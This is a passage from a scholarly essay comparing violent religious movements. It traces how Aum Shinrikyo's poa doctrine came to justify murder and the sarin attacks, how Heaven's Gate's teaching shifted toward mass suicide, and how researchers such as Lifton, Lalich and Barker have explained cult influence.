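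In a taped seminar talk that Watanabe found, a follower asked Asahara what "perfect merit" was. Asahara replied that on trains he gave up his seat to an old person only after judging whether it would help them, because the discomfort of standing could reduce their bad karma. He then told stories of two Tibetan Buddhist masters, one who had killed fish and sent their souls to a higher world, and another who had killed a robber on a teacher's orders and advanced through the merit. Asahara said that when a guru orders a killing, the victim's time to die may have come, and the guru has a disciple carry out the *poa* at the best moment.

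He ended by recommending the ordinary Buddhist rules against killing, stealing and lying as the safe course. Nobody on the tape sounds disturbed, which Watanabe takes as a sign that guru worship was already established. The audience may also have understood the stories as remarks about legendary masters. Early members knew the material from their reading group on a 1981 Japanese book about Tibetan practice, which contained the story of the fish.

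| Date | What Asahara taught | What was happening in Aum |
|---|---|---|
| January 1987 | A disciple who kills on a guru's orders may help the victim | No known violence |
| Autumn 1988 | Ill-treatment removes bad karma | Beatings; leaders conceal Majima's death |
| February 1989 | Senior disciples must be ready to kill if the guru orders it | Disciples murder Taguchi |
| 7 April 1989 | Killing someone who does evil benefits that person | Aum is waiting for legal recognition |
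| 24 September 1989 | Both killer and victim benefit | Aum has had recognition for a month |
| March–April 1990 | People today can be saved only through *poa* | Work on weapons begins |

These dates rule out the simplest version of Reader's claim, because Asahara had described a guru-ordered killing as a benefit to the victim some 20 months before Majima died. But Shimada also pointed out that the 1987 talk lacks the later argument that killing saves people from the bad karma they would otherwise acquire. That argument appears in the dated sermons only after Taguchi's murder. Watanabe's chronology dates wider preaching in favour of killing to around April 1988, but he cites no tape for that entry.

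The murder seems to have turned a story about exceptional masters into a rule that disciples could apply to a living person. Watanabe suggested in his earlier article that Asahara needed the rule to calm the men who had carried out the killing. The story still mattered, because it gave the leaders a religious word for the killing before they committed it in February 1989.

The tape also changes the comparison with the other groups. If talk of death counts as the first step towards violence, as it does for Peoples Temple and Heaven's Gate, then Aum took that step less than three years after its yoga class opened and eight years before the subway attack.

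### From one victim to everyone

Opposition to Aum became organised from mid-1989. In June, a group of lawyers that included Tsutsumi Sakamoto began acting for families whose children had vanished into Aum's communes. In October, the weekly magazine *Sunday Mainichi* ran a hostile series on Aum, and the families formed an association. Sakamoto was also preparing to sue over the "blood initiation", in which followers paid a million yen to drink what Aum described as Asahara's blood. On 31 October, three Aum leaders visited him at his law firm. On 4 November, disciples murdered him, his wife and their infant son at home.

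The killers left an Aum badge behind, but the police did not solve the case until members confessed in 1995. So for nearly six years, Aum's leaders had evidence that murder worked, because it had silenced a witness and a lawyer and nobody had gone to prison.

According to the prosecutors, Asahara first applied *poa* to Aum's enemies and then to their families, on the ground that the families lived on money earned by obstructing the truth. From about April 1990 he applied it to the general public. The prosecutors dated only this last change, so their summary doesn't show whether he included families before the murder of Sakamoto's wife and son or afterwards, to excuse it.

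The last change followed a humiliating election in February 1990, when Asahara and 24 disciples stood for parliament and all lost. Asahara received 1,783 votes. Renunciates whom Aum had brought out to campaign used the chance to escape. Watanabe reports that Asahara spoke of dissolving the group, which suggests that violence was not yet the only option. Instead, he blamed a conspiracy, tightened discipline and had disciples begin work on biological weapons. In March he told leaders that *poa* was the only remedy for humanity today.

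In April about 1,270 followers attended a seminar on the remote island of Ishigaki, where Asahara warned of a coming catastrophe. According to Watanabe's chronology, which relies partly on trial documents, the trip was meant to keep members out of Tokyo during a planned attack on the city, which failed. Many of those present became renunciates and gave Aum everything they owned. The number of renunciates rose from about 300 to 800, and the donations rescued Aum's finances. For most of them, the prophecy was a reason to join a commune, and they had no way of knowing that their leaders were trying to cause a disaster.

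### Matsumoto and Tokyo

Aum continued to work on weapons in secret, and several more attempts failed. In 1993 disciples made the nerve agent sarin. Asahara moved the date of the final war from 1999 to 1997 and then to 1995. In June 1994 Aum reorganised itself as a shadow state with 22 ministries and Asahara as "sacred ruler".

On 27 June 1994 disciples released sarin beside housing for court staff in the city of Matsumoto. Aum had bought land there for a new building, and residents had gone to court to stop it. According to *松本サリン事件*, an account by Japan's Ministry of Justice, Asahara expected another unfavourable ruling that July and wanted to kill the judges. The attack killed eight people (seven in some accounts) and injured about 140. Suspicion at first fell on the resident who had reported the gas.

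On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near Aum's main commune at Kamikuishiki, in the Mount Fuji region. In February members abducted Kiyoshi Kariya, whose sister had fled the group, and he died in captivity. Asahara expected a police raid. On 18 March he put Hideo Murai, the head of Aum's science ministry, in charge of an attack on the subway lines that served the government district. The attack two days later killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800, according to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency. The injury figure counts people who received compensation under a later law, so it is higher than estimates made at the time. Criminal cases established 28 killings by Aum in all, according to Inoue (2018), *オウム真理教事件を契機に創発した議論の展開*.

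When the attackers returned, Asahara reportedly told them the attack was *poa* and had them recite a verse of thanks 10,000 times. Watanabe notes that the aim had been to disrupt a police investigation. By this stage the doctrine could justify almost any tactical decision as an act of mercy, so it explains how disciples could live with killing commuters, but not why their leaders chose that target on that morning.

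### Doctors and scientists

Police found a list of 1,114 commune members, three-quarters of whom were in their twenties or thirties. Several leaders had given up promising careers. Besides Hayashi, they included Tomomasa Nakagawa, another doctor; Yoshinobu Aoyama, who had been the youngest person to pass Japan's bar examination; and the science graduates Seiichi Endo and Masami Tsuchiya, who worked on the weapons.

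Reader thinks such people joined because success had not given them a sense of purpose and they considered Japanese society too materialistic. In a talk that Shimazono quotes, Asahara addressed this dissatisfaction by describing someone who tires of oranges, moves on to apples and then tires of those too. He said the same was true of cars and lovers. He offered instead a demanding discipline with stages to pass, which would have felt familiar to people who had spent their youth preparing for examinations.

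Their education did not protect them from the doctrine. Followers listened to recordings that repeated lines such as "My doubts are illusions caused by earthly desire". Some recited a pledge to Aum, Asahara and Shiva for 16 to 20 hours a day. A chemist who accepts that doubt is a symptom of earthly desire can still do excellent work but lose the ability to object to its purpose.

Many people in Japan explained all this as mind control. *The "Mind Control Fantasy" in Japan After Aum Shinrikyo* (Ota, 2025) reports that Aum's leaders also believed in mind control but tried it on followers without success. The dates also count against mind control as an explanation for the first murders, because the leaders began giving followers LSD and using electric shocks to erase memories in 1994, five years after disciples killed Taguchi and the Sakamotos.

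Nakagawa, a doctor, felt elated when Asahara chose him for the Sakamoto murders. He took the order as proof that he had risen above ordinary morality and could save others by killing them. Asahara had made participation an honour, so refusing would have meant giving up spiritual rank as well as disobeying him.

Most members never faced that choice. Murai supervised what insiders called "secret work", and most members knew nothing about it, according to Reader (2002) in *Dramatic Confrontations*. Even some senior figures did not know how large the weapons programme was. Friendships among members were also weak, in Shimazono's account, because each renunciate's training depended on a direct bond with Asahara. A member who noticed something odd had few people to discuss it with.

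Secrecy also makes refusals hard to count. The accounts of the Taguchi and Sakamoto murders name no senior disciple who refused to take part, but Asahara probably approached people he expected to agree. Others refused by leaving, as Taguchi tried to do and as the renunciates did during the election campaign. By 1994 leaders were kidnapping people who fled and killing dissidents, telling themselves that this saved the runaways from hell.

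In Aum, only a small group of leaders and specialists had to abandon the norm against killing, whereas almost the whole Peoples Temple community rehearsed its own death. Between 80 and 90 percent of Aum's members left after the arrests of 1995. Some may have left only because the organisation was ruined, but so many left that it is unlikely most had accepted murder as part of their faith.

### Whose idea was it?

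At his trial Asahara claimed that his disciples were responsible. The court did not believe him and sentenced him to death in 2004. Japan executed him and 12 disciples in July 2018. Confessions attribute the orders for the main attacks to him, but important testimony is missing. Asahara largely refused to cooperate with the court and seems to have suffered a mental collapse. A man stabbed Murai to death in front of television cameras in April 1995, before the police could question him about his conversations with Asahara.

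Senior disciples not only obeyed Asahara but also competed for his favour by suggesting people to kill, Reader writes in the World Religions and Spirituality Project entry. They also stood to gain from *poa* itself, which gave them power over life and death and a higher spiritual rank. Yoshihiro Inoue, who headed Aum's intelligence ministry, said after his arrest that disciples believed they had to make Asahara's prophecies come true. If so, they could have taken a sermon about the coming war as an instruction even when Asahara gave no order.

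In planning poison gas production in 1993, Asahara set the direction and his disciple Murai worked out how large it could be. In March, according to Watanabe's chronology, Asahara told Murai to have a chemist begin research on mass-producing the gas. In August Murai returned with a plan for production on an enormous scale, and Asahara approved it.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who wrote *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999), thought Asahara and his disciples depended on each other. Watanabe, who helped him with the Japanese sources, reports that Lifton privately believed Asahara could not remain a guru without disciples and broke down when some of them, especially Inoue, turned against him in court. This diagnosis is speculative, and Japanese observers have disagreed about whether the breakdown was genuine, but it fits Weber's point that a charismatic leader needs constant recognition.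 Disciples who expected prophecies and harsher training rewarded Asahara for supplying them.

The disciples' eagerness explains the growing scale of the violence better than it explains how the violence began. In the Taguchi case, the leaders asked whether disciples would kill on the guru's orders, which implies that the order would come from Asahara.

### Internal causes and outside pressure

Reader argues that the main causes were internal. Too few people answered Asahara's call, members defected, the move from city centres to rural communes cut followers off, and Asahara's reported illness added to the sense of crisis. The strongest evidence for this view is that the beatings, Majima's concealed death and Taguchi's murder all came before the lawyers, the magazine and the relatives' association began their campaigns. Reader did write in Fair Observer that leaders hid Majima's death partly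 for fear of feeding growing opposition, but opposition in 1988 was mild. An ordinary inspection by officials who could grant Aum a benefit it wanted mattered more.

Reader's four causes are not equally well supported. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, calls Aum's failure to attract enough followers a significant factor in its violence. Yet membership had grown more than eightyfold in the two years before Majima died, so Aum was failing only relative to Asahara's target of 30,000 enlightened people. Defection has better support, since the first person Aum murdered was a member who wanted to leave. The communes gave leaders control over followers, and the beatings began within weeks of the Mount Fuji commune's opening, but frustration over the target could also explain that timing. Illness is the least convincing cause, since Shimazono mentions it as a possible reason for Aum's renewed hostility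 in late 1992, long after the first murders.

Other writers give more weight to outside pressure. *Violence and New Religious Movements*, an article that compares Aum with Peoples Temple, argues that rejection by society deepened the conflict between prophecy and reality, and that what mattered was the pressure members perceived, whether or not it was real. This explains why Aum's leaders could see an attack on strangers as self-defence. But Asahara created much of that perception himself. In October 1993 he preached that enemies were attacking the communes with poison gas, while his own disciples were making it. Perceived pressure of this kind is partly a tool of leadership, so it can't be treated simply as an outside cause.

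Real conflicts affected whom Aum attacked and when. Sakamoto was investigating the group, the Matsumoto judges were hearing a case against it, and the subway attack came just before an expected raid. Outside pressure explains less about the decision to arm. Asahara ordered work on biological weapons months before a police search in October 1990, although an account on the website of Japan's Ministry of Justice suggests that Aum armed itself because it saw that search and its election defeat as state oppression.

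Police searched Aum's commune in Namino, a village in southern Japan, over suspected violations of land law. According to Watanabe's chronology, the search disrupted a plan for mass killing that the officers apparently did not know about. Outside intervention may therefore have delayed violence. It also led the village to pay Aum 920 million yen, half its annual budget, to leave.

Asahara's return to predictions of imminent war in late 1992 is hard to explain mainly by outside hostility, because Aum's image had improved in 1991 and 1992. Scholars and commentators defended the group, and many viewers thought it had won a televised debate with a rival religion. The growing threat to Aum was that members were losing interest. Shimazono points out that more people were leaving the communes and few were replacing them. He suggests, while admitting that this is largely conjecture, that the leaders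 wanted a dramatic prophecy to restore a sense of purpose.

### What survived

Aum's successors provide a rough test of which features lead to violence. In February 2025 they had about 1,600 members, including some 250 renunciates, according to the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *オウム真理教の危険性*. The largest group, Aleph, still teaches absolute devotion to Asahara. In September 2025 a government commission found that his second son and his widow were officers of Aleph. The son stated his wishes at online meetings, and a joint council followed them in its decisions. The ministry reports that he also supplied his own hair for initiations, which recalls the 1980s, when followers drank water in which Asahara's hair had been boiled. In 2026 police searched the family's home and found tens of millions of yen in cash, according to The Tokyo Reporter's *Police seize tens of millions of yen in raid on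 home* (2026).

The ministry also reports that the successors keep a system of ranks and a closed society. They have renounced violence, and no one has linked them to another mass killing in three decades. Guru worship, rank and seclusion are therefore not enough to produce one. But Asahara spent those years in prison until his execution, and inspectors can enter the groups' buildings under an order that, as Gunma Prefecture's *凶悪事件を行った「オウム真理教」の動向と対策* notes, runs until the end of January 2027. When Aum's leaders burnt Majima's body in 1988, they had a living guru and no inspectors had a right to enter. This record therefore cannot show whether the successors stayed peaceful because they lost their leader, changed their teaching or were under state surveillance. The security agency that supervises them still considers them dangerous, though it also has an institutional interest in continuing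 the surveillance.

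## Heaven's Gate: observers inside the group and its own archive

No trial followed the deaths in Heaven's Gate, because the people who planned them were among the dead. Most of what we know comes from two sociologists who had joined under false pretences 22 years earlier, from former members, and from writings and videos that the group left for the public. The group formed around Marshall Applewhite, a former music professor, and Bonnie Nettles, a nurse interested in the occult, who met in Houston in 1972. They later called themselves Do and Ti, after notes of the musical scale. The group used the name Heaven's Gate only in its last years.

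### Two sociologists pose as recruits

In 1975 Robert Balch, a sociologist at the University of Montana, watched 25 members present their message at a meeting in Prescott, Arizona. The members expected to leave Earth soon on a spacecraft. Cornwell, a journalist who profiled Balch for *Times Higher Education* after the deaths, writes that Balch considered asking to come along openly and document their last days on the planet. Instead he and a student, David Taylor, posed as recruits and stayed for two months, writing their notes in toilet cubicles. Balch put up flyers, sat beside speakers at meetings as a "buffer" against negative thoughts from the audience, and roamed southern California with three other members, begging for petrol and food.

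An open observer would probably have learned less, since members might have hidden their doubts from a sociologist. But nobody in the group had agreed to be studied, and Balch helped to recruit people to a cause he did not believe in. His recruiting looks worse now than it could have in 1975, when followers expected to board the spacecraft alive. The deception also affects the evidence, because an observer in a travelling party of four may have changed how the other three behaved. Applewhite later thanked Balch in a note for trying to stay objective, but Applewhite could not consent on behalf of followers who had confided in Balch because they thought he was a fellow believer.

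The timing of the fieldwork limits it more than the secrecy does. Balch and Taylor left before the leaders imposed their strictest rules in 1976, and Balch stopped tracking the group in the early 1980s because it had become so secretive. He next met members in 1994, when two came to interview him for a documentary. On the night the police found the bodies, he told callers that this did not sound like the group he had studied. He had known several of the dead, yet he could not say when the idea of suicide had taken hold. He and Taylor therefore saw first-hand how people joined and drifted away in 1975, but had to reconstruct the path to suicide afterwards.

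The group's own archive helps fill that gap. In April 1996 the group put a book on its website, written mostly by Applewhite, that included old flyers, advertisements and position papers. It also left members' written exit statements and two farewell videos, one of Applewhite and one of his followers, most of them speaking in pairs. According to Gizmodo, surviving believers still maintain the site, which includes many hours of earlier recordings. The psychologist Michael Nielsen copied the site for his students, and *Michael Nielsen's Mirror of "Heaven's Gate"* preserves the pages unaltered apart from some dead links.

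These documents let a reader compare what the leaders promised in different years. They are much weaker evidence of what members privately thought. The group wrote them to persuade outsiders, the hundreds of people who left hardly appear in them, and the exit statements come only from people who had already decided to die.

### Boarding alive

Nettles and Applewhite believed they were the two witnesses in the Book of Revelation, who rise and ascend to heaven after their enemies kill them. In their version, a spacecraft would collect them three and a half days after their deaths, an event they called "the Demonstration." The teaching therefore included the leaders' deaths from the start, but enemies would kill them, and followers did not have to die. An early advertisement announced that the pair would "literally (physically) return to that next evolutionary level in a spacecraft" within months.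 Followers would go too, after a discipline called "the Process" had changed their bodies into those of a sexless, more advanced species. The leaders compared this change to a caterpillar becoming a butterfly.

Recruitment went well at first. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's profile of the group, about 200 people came to a meeting at Waldport, Oregon, in September 1975, and 33 of them gave up their homes to join. Most followers rarely saw the leaders, who travelled separately and then withdrew from public view. The spacecraft did not come, and roughly half the members left when the leaders split the group into scattered cells and imposed strict rules. *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool* (Lalich, 2004) describes a loss of half or more in 1976, when the leaders gathered everyone at a camp near Laramie, Wyoming. The two accounts may refer to the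 same departures.

At its peak the group had around 200 members, and 38 followers eventually died with Applewhite. At least about four in five of the peak members therefore left, and probably more, because some of the 38 joined late. The leaders did little to stop them. Balch recalled that people who needed persuading "obviously weren't ready to leave the planet". Wessinger (1998), in *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, adds that the leaders encouraged doubters to leave and even offered them money. Selective exit was therefore the group's policy, whereas Peoples Temple and Aum tried to keep people in.

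### A monastery without walls

In April 1976 the leaders announced that the "Harvest is closed" and stopped recruiting. They now ran the group as a class that trained students for life in the "Next Level", their name for a physical heaven inhabited by advanced beings. Students reported to a central post every twelve minutes in case the leaders needed something. Students who were away were supposed to stop what they were doing and "tune in" mentally. Rules set the diameter of a pancake and the amount of toothpaste on a brush. Students confessed lapses at "slippage meetings" and spent days in silence, a practice known as "tomb time".

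Other rules cut the students' ties to their old lives. The leaders gave each member a partner of the opposite sex but forbade any physical relationship and discouraged friendship, so the partner was more a monitor than a companion. In a later version of the system, members asked a "check partner" every day whether they had behaved differently from the leaders. Members took new names ending in "-ody", which Applewhite explained as diminutives suitable for children. Men shaved off their beards, women gave up jewellery, and everyone wore nylon anoraks and hoods. In the early years the leaders also banned newspapers, television and calls to parents.

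The group lived in campgrounds and later in rented suburban houses, so a member could usually leave by walking to the road. The rules isolated members, partly by leaving them little free time. The leaders later relaxed this isolation, letting members phone their families in 1982 and allowing short visits for Mother's Day in 1983. Members told relatives that they were studying computers at a monastery, and then returned to the group.

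Those visits are hard to reconcile with any theory in which isolation has to keep tightening until a group turns deadly. By the mid-1990s, when his students accepted suicide, Applewhite supervised them less closely than he had in the 1970s. Perhaps the early regime had changed them enough that it no longer needed enforcement, or perhaps the people who would have needed enforcement had left. The record can't separate these explanations, because the leaders imposed the regime on everyone at about the time the least committed were leaving.

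### The death of Bonnie Nettles

In 1983 surgeons removed one of Nettles's eyes because of cancer, and she died in 1985. Her death contradicted the group's teaching in several ways. She had died of an illness rather than being killed by enemies, and no one had seen her rise. Most importantly, she had left behind an unchanged human body, although the group's discipline was supposed to turn such bodies into new ones.

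Applewhite told the others that Nettles had too much energy to stay on Earth and had abandoned her body to go to the Next Level, where she would wait for them. He said he had stayed behind because he still had more to learn. This explanation repaired the doctrine by changing one part of it. According to Balch, members had always expected to take their bodies, which they called "vehicles", with them. After 1985, the doctrine held that a person could reach the Next Level without the human body. The Next Level was still a physical place, a spacecraft would still come, and Nettles was still a guide.

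Only one member left the group because of Nettles's death. The new teaching also gave the others a reason to look forward to leaving their bodies, because the person they most wanted to see again had already left hers. Applewhite began to call her "the Father" and lectured beside an empty white chair kept for her.

Balch told Cornwell that Nettles's death "was not part of the game plan" and made the group reconsider how it might leave the planet. This convincingly explains how suicide became thinkable, but not why anyone chose it. Most religions teach that the dead have gone to a better place without concluding that the living should follow them. Nettles had not killed herself, and another nine years passed before the group publicly raised the possibility of abandoning its bodies.

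### How an exception became the plan

The group was almost invisible for several years after 1985. In 1992 it reappeared as Total Overcomers Anonymous, with a series of video lectures broadcast by satellite. Its numbers had fallen to as few as 26, and the defections seem to have made Applewhite feel that time was short. In May 1993 the group placed a full-page advertisement in *USA Today*, warning that the Earth was about to be "spaded under" and making a "final offer" of escape. About 20 people responded, apparently most of them former members. Some of those who died in 1997 had therefore left the group, lived outside it and chosen to return.

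The next change is clearest in Heaven's Gate's *Our Position Against Suicide*, an undated page from its website. The page mentions the siege of the Branch Davidians at Waco, so it must be later than the spring of 1993. The group wrote that it fully expected to board a spacecraft "in our physical bodies". It then described Masada, the fortress where, according to tradition, besieged Jewish rebels killed themselves around 73 AD to avoid capture by the Romans. It said members had "thoroughly discussed" leaving their bodies under such conditions and had prepared themselves mentally, although they saw no need to consider it seriously yet. The group also redefined suicide, giving its "true meaning" as turning against the Next Level when it was on offer.

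The exception applied to people facing torture or murder by a besieging army. No one ever besieged Heaven's Gate, but members had now agreed that killing oneself was sometimes right, so Applewhite later only had to persuade them to widen the conditions. The new definition made this easier because it counted staying alive on Earth, rather than killing oneself, as suicide. Applewhite used the same argument in his farewell video.

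| Date | How followers expected to reach the Next Level | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Alive, in a transformed body | First public meetings |
| 1985 | Nettles has gone without her body | Her death from cancer |
| Undated, after spring 1993 | Alive, but suicide is acceptable under siege | The deaths at Waco |
| August 1994 | Members may have to shed their bodies | Renewed recruitment |
| March 1997 | Members must leave their bodies to board | Arrival of Comet Hale-Bopp |

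The order of the third and fourth rows is uncertain. The website page may be later than the August 1994 poster, in which the group stated in capital letters that the "shedding" of bodies might be necessary. If so, the group was still telling the public that it expected to board alive after it had begun to prepare for the alternative. In either order, each step was small and kept most of the earlier teaching.

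Sex had always been forbidden, and in the 1990s some members took medication to suppress sexual desire. Applewhite and seven others then had themselves castrated. Members who had accepted irreversible surgery to become less human may have found it easier to give up their bodies altogether. But most of those who died had not had the surgery, so it was not a necessary step.

The comet explains the date of the suicides better than the decision to die, because the poster had appeared almost a year before astronomers discovered Hale-Bopp. In late 1996 rumours spread online that an object was following the comet, and Applewhite concluded that it was a spacecraft with Nettles aboard. In February 1997 members announced on their website that the comet was the marker they had been waiting for.

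By then the group was renting a mansion in Rancho Santa Fe, near San Diego. It asked people not to visit in the third week of March 1997, and members recorded their farewells. They died over about three days. On 26 March Rio DiAngelo, who had left during the group's final weeks, found the bodies of Applewhite and 38 followers, 21 women and 17 men. The youngest was 26, the oldest 72, and the average 47.

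### Web designers who could look it up

Members earned money by designing websites under the name Higher Source. They dealt with clients, posted on the internet and could read anything there that contradicted Applewhite, including arguments over the comet. So although the group had banned newspapers and television in the 1970s, screening of outside news can't explain the deaths.

The doctrine gave members reasons to discount what they found. Applewhite taught that evil space beings, the Luciferians, spread false information among humans and had corrupted many religious and moral teachers. He also taught that he alone was in contact with the Next Level. Even an honest, expert astronomer therefore had no authority on the question that mattered to members. The group wrote that "whether Hale-Bopp has a 'companion' or not is irrelevant from our perspective". For them the comet's arrival was the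 sign, so evidence that no spacecraft accompanied it could no longer count against the departure.

When members posted their message online, many readers mocked it. Lalich thinks the response added to their frustration and contributed to the decision to leave. Members could also take mockery as confirmation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member is 90 percent sure of the doctrine. She expects 90 percent of readers to ridicule her if it is false, and 99 percent if it is true, since the Luciferians would then be turning them against her. If a reader ridicules her, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts her confidence at

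(0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.91.

She has read the criticism, reasoned correctly from her own assumptions and become slightly more certain. More criticism of the same kind would not help her. She would need evidence she did not already expect, or a reason to doubt her assumption about the Luciferians.

Failed predictions were harder to absorb than ridicule because they contradicted what the leaders had said would happen. The leaders coped by reinterpreting the failures. When a spacecraft was due at the Wyoming camp, Nettles announced that the visit had been cancelled. In Texas, followers waited outside all night for a landing and were then told that it had been a test. Wessinger notes that doubters left after such disappointments. Their departure meant that fewer people inside the group would object when the next prediction failed.

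Lalich, who coined the term "bounded choice", calls the result a "self-sealing system", in which everything that happens seems to support the belief. The term fits the last years well but not the earlier ones, when the group was less closed and failed predictions and hard rules drove most members out.

### The missing siege

Heaven's Gate faced no external threat, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's profile. Members owned a few guns but never used them, and no campaign by officials or relatives threatened the group in 1997.

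Wessinger argues that religious groups expecting a catastrophic end to the world are likely to turn violent when they feel persecuted and believe their ultimate goal is failing. She applies this to Heaven's Gate, citing its hostile press in the 1970s and Applewhite's earlier loss of jobs and social standing because of his bisexuality. The idea of a failing goal fits the group well, since predictions had failed, the expected bodily change had not happened, few people were listening, and Applewhite was ageing. Persecution is a poor fit. The press coverage was two decades old, and if bad publicity and rude replies online count as persecution, nearly all new religions have experienced it. Members did fear persecution, as their interest in Masada and Waco shows, but this fear came largely from the group's own teaching.

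Many commentators attributed the deaths to brainwashing. According to the project's profile, however, only a small proportion of those who heard the message joined, and most of them later left. This is a strong argument against any technique that works on everybody, but a weaker one about the 38, because a method that fails with most people may still affect those who stay for twenty years. Their age also made it harder to leave. A woman who had joined at 25 and was now 47 had no career under her own name, perhaps little contact with her family, and no close friends except people who were about to die. The leaders' offers of money made leaving easier but could not make up for those years.

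### Applewhite's decision and his followers' readiness

In *Making Sense of the Heaven's Gate Suicides*, Balch and Taylor (2002) try to explain why members killed themselves when the leaders had originally taught that only a living body could enter heaven. They find that the suicides were carefully planned and that the evidence suggests they were voluntary. Investigators saw no sign of a struggle, and members appeared excited in the farewell videos. They attribute the members' acceptance of suicide to their long commitment. Members had organised their lives around Applewhite's interpretations for many years, and his latest one made sense to them because it explained Nettles's death, their own discipline and the long wait.

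This account fits the gradual changes in doctrine better than a theory of sudden madness does. The videos support it less strongly, since members made them for outsiders after the decision and had good reason to look happy. Signs of a struggle would have proved coercion, but their absence does not show whether someone went along for fear of being left alone. One follower said in an exit statement that once Applewhite had gone, there would be "nothing left here on the face of the Earth for me", which suggests that this fear was real.

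Applewhite almost certainly made the proposal. He was the only person with the authority to change the doctrine, and he had reason to hurry because he had severe heart disease. He told some followers he thought he was dying. He had no successor, and Wessinger thinks he probably doubted the group would stay faithful after his death. He and Nettles had also trained followers to respond to hints. According to Lalich, they would explain what they were going to do, tell followers to decide for themselves, and make clear which answer they wanted. A group used to this could make a unanimous "choice" without being given an order.

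As early as 1975, the leaders asked followers whether they would bear arms or "do anything" for the cause. Many demanding movements ask such questions in some form, so they do not show that the leaders were already planning suicide. But the same question meant something different to followers in 1975, most of whom would soon leave, than it did to those who remained in the 1990s. If Applewhite had proposed suicide at Waldport, he would probably have lost almost everyone, and he would have contradicted the promise that had drawn them there.

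After Nettles died, Applewhite became depressed and seems to have doubted his mission, but his students encouraged him to continue. Without their support the group might have ended in 1985. This mutual dependence was a gentler form of the one Lifton saw between Asahara and his disciples. However, nothing in the record suggests that the followers were the first to propose dying.

The strongest evidence that followers were themselves ready to die comes from after Applewhite's death. In May 1997 two believers who had not been at the mansion tried to kill themselves, and one of them, Wayne Cooke, died. The other, Chuck Humphrey, a former member who had set up web pages about the group's beliefs, killed himself in 1998. No leader was there to ask them to do it, and both could have followed weeks of public discussion about the deaths. Grief may have mattered as much as doctrine, since each had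 lost most of the people he had lived with for years.

*The Faithful Among Us* (Chua-Eoan, 1997), in *Time*, reported that some other believers were still meeting and posting web pages in April 1997. DiAngelo found a reason to stay alive in the same teaching that the others followed when they killed themselves. He had left because he believed he had "work to do outside the class for the Next Level". He kept in touch with the group, received its farewell videos and went on spreading its message.

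## Interviews with members and leavers: control, conversion and choice

Rio DiAngelo and the 38 followers who died with Applewhite had lived under the same rules and accepted the same teaching, but only he left. Documents rarely explain such differences, so researchers have also interviewed people who joined, stayed in or left demanding groups. Their longest dispute is over "brainwashing". Barker (1986) wrote in *Religious Movements* that most of the idea's academic defenders were psychologists and psychiatrists, while sociologists tended to dismiss it.

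### Lifton's eight features

Robert Jay Lifton studied prisoners decades before he wrote about Aum. In the mid-1950s, he interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people in Hong Kong who had gone through "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme of confession and re-education. He drew eight features from these interviews, and *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) offers them as criteria for judging any environment. The examples in the table come from the three groups already described, not from Lifton's book.

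| Feature | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Limits what members hear and say, until they censor their own thoughts | Jones supplied the news at Jonestown |
| Mystical manipulation | Makes events that leaders have planned look like signs from a higher power | Jones's fake healings |
| Demand for purity | Divides the world into good and evil, so that members feel guilty for falling short | Heaven's Gate's rules against human habits |
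| Cult of confession | Gives the group members' secrets and power over them | "Catharsis" in Peoples Temple |
| Sacred science | Presents doctrine as both holy and scientifically certain | Applewhite's physical heaven, which people reached by spacecraft |
| Loading the language | Replaces argument with stock phrases and special terms | Aum's use of *poa* for murder |
| Doctrine over person | Makes members reinterpret any experience that contradicts the doctrine | Aum's teaching that pain removed bad karma |
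| Dispensing of existence | Lets the group decide whose lives have value | Aum's killing of opponents |

Examples for every row are easy to find but prove little, because a peaceful monastery also has confession, a special vocabulary and an ideal of purity. Counting features would also give jargon the same weight as a claim to decide who may live. Many of the people Lifton interviewed had been in prison, so we can't tell from their experience whether the same methods would hold someone who was free to leave.

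### How bounded choice closes off alternatives

Lalich tried to explain why people stay without a lock on the door. She developed the theory of bounded choice by comparing Heaven's Gate with the Democratic Workers Party, a radical left-wing group to which she had once belonged. For Heaven's Gate she interviewed former members, sympathisers and relatives, and analysed the group's writings and recordings. She borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people choose sensibly but only among the options they can see, using limited information. In Lalich's theory the group narrows those options through four connected parts:

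- Charismatic authority is the emotional bond that makes the leader's wishes seem legitimate.
- The transcendent belief system explains past, present and future, and prescribes how members must change themselves to be saved.
- Systems of control are the open rules and procedures that govern members' behaviour.
- Systems of influence are the informal pressures of group life, such as copying other members and knowing that they are watching.

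A member who starts to doubt an instruction can't take the doubt to the leader, who is out of reach. Under the group's doctrine, her doubt shows how much she still has to change. The rules forbid discussing it, and the friends she might ask are watching her for signs of weakness. She could probably get around any one of these barriers. A distant leader matters less if friends will talk, and a strict rule matters less if the doctrine leaves room for argument. When all four barriers are in place, the only explanation she can safely act on is that something is wrong with her, so she works harder at changing herself. Lalich uses Lifton's term "personal closure" for the end of this process, when the member can't imagine a life outside the group.

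Heaven's Gate taught members early on that feeling drawn to the message proved they carried a "deposit" of knowledge from the Next Level. Later, members came to believe that they were a crew in borrowed bodies and had never been human. A woman who believed this could still walk out and phone her parents, but in her eyes she would have been leaving her real family to live among strangers.

Lalich concludes that a truly devoted member has no choices except those the group provides. DiAngelo's departure shows that this is too strong. If we answer that he can't have been truly devoted, no departure could ever count against the theory. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the group changes which options seem real or bearable, more for some members than for others. Lalich also worked backwards from a known ending, the mass suicide, in which most people who had ever joined Heaven's Gate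 took no part.

### Barker's workshop figures

The brainwashing dispute centred on the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954. His young Western followers, whom the press called "Moonies", gave up careers to sell flowers in the street and married partners he chose for them. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced the movement. Defenders of the practice argued that the movement's techniques were almost irresistible and their effects almost irreversible.

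Barker set out to test this. It took her about two years to get access on her own terms, which included independent funding and a full list of British members so that she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups, and lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time.

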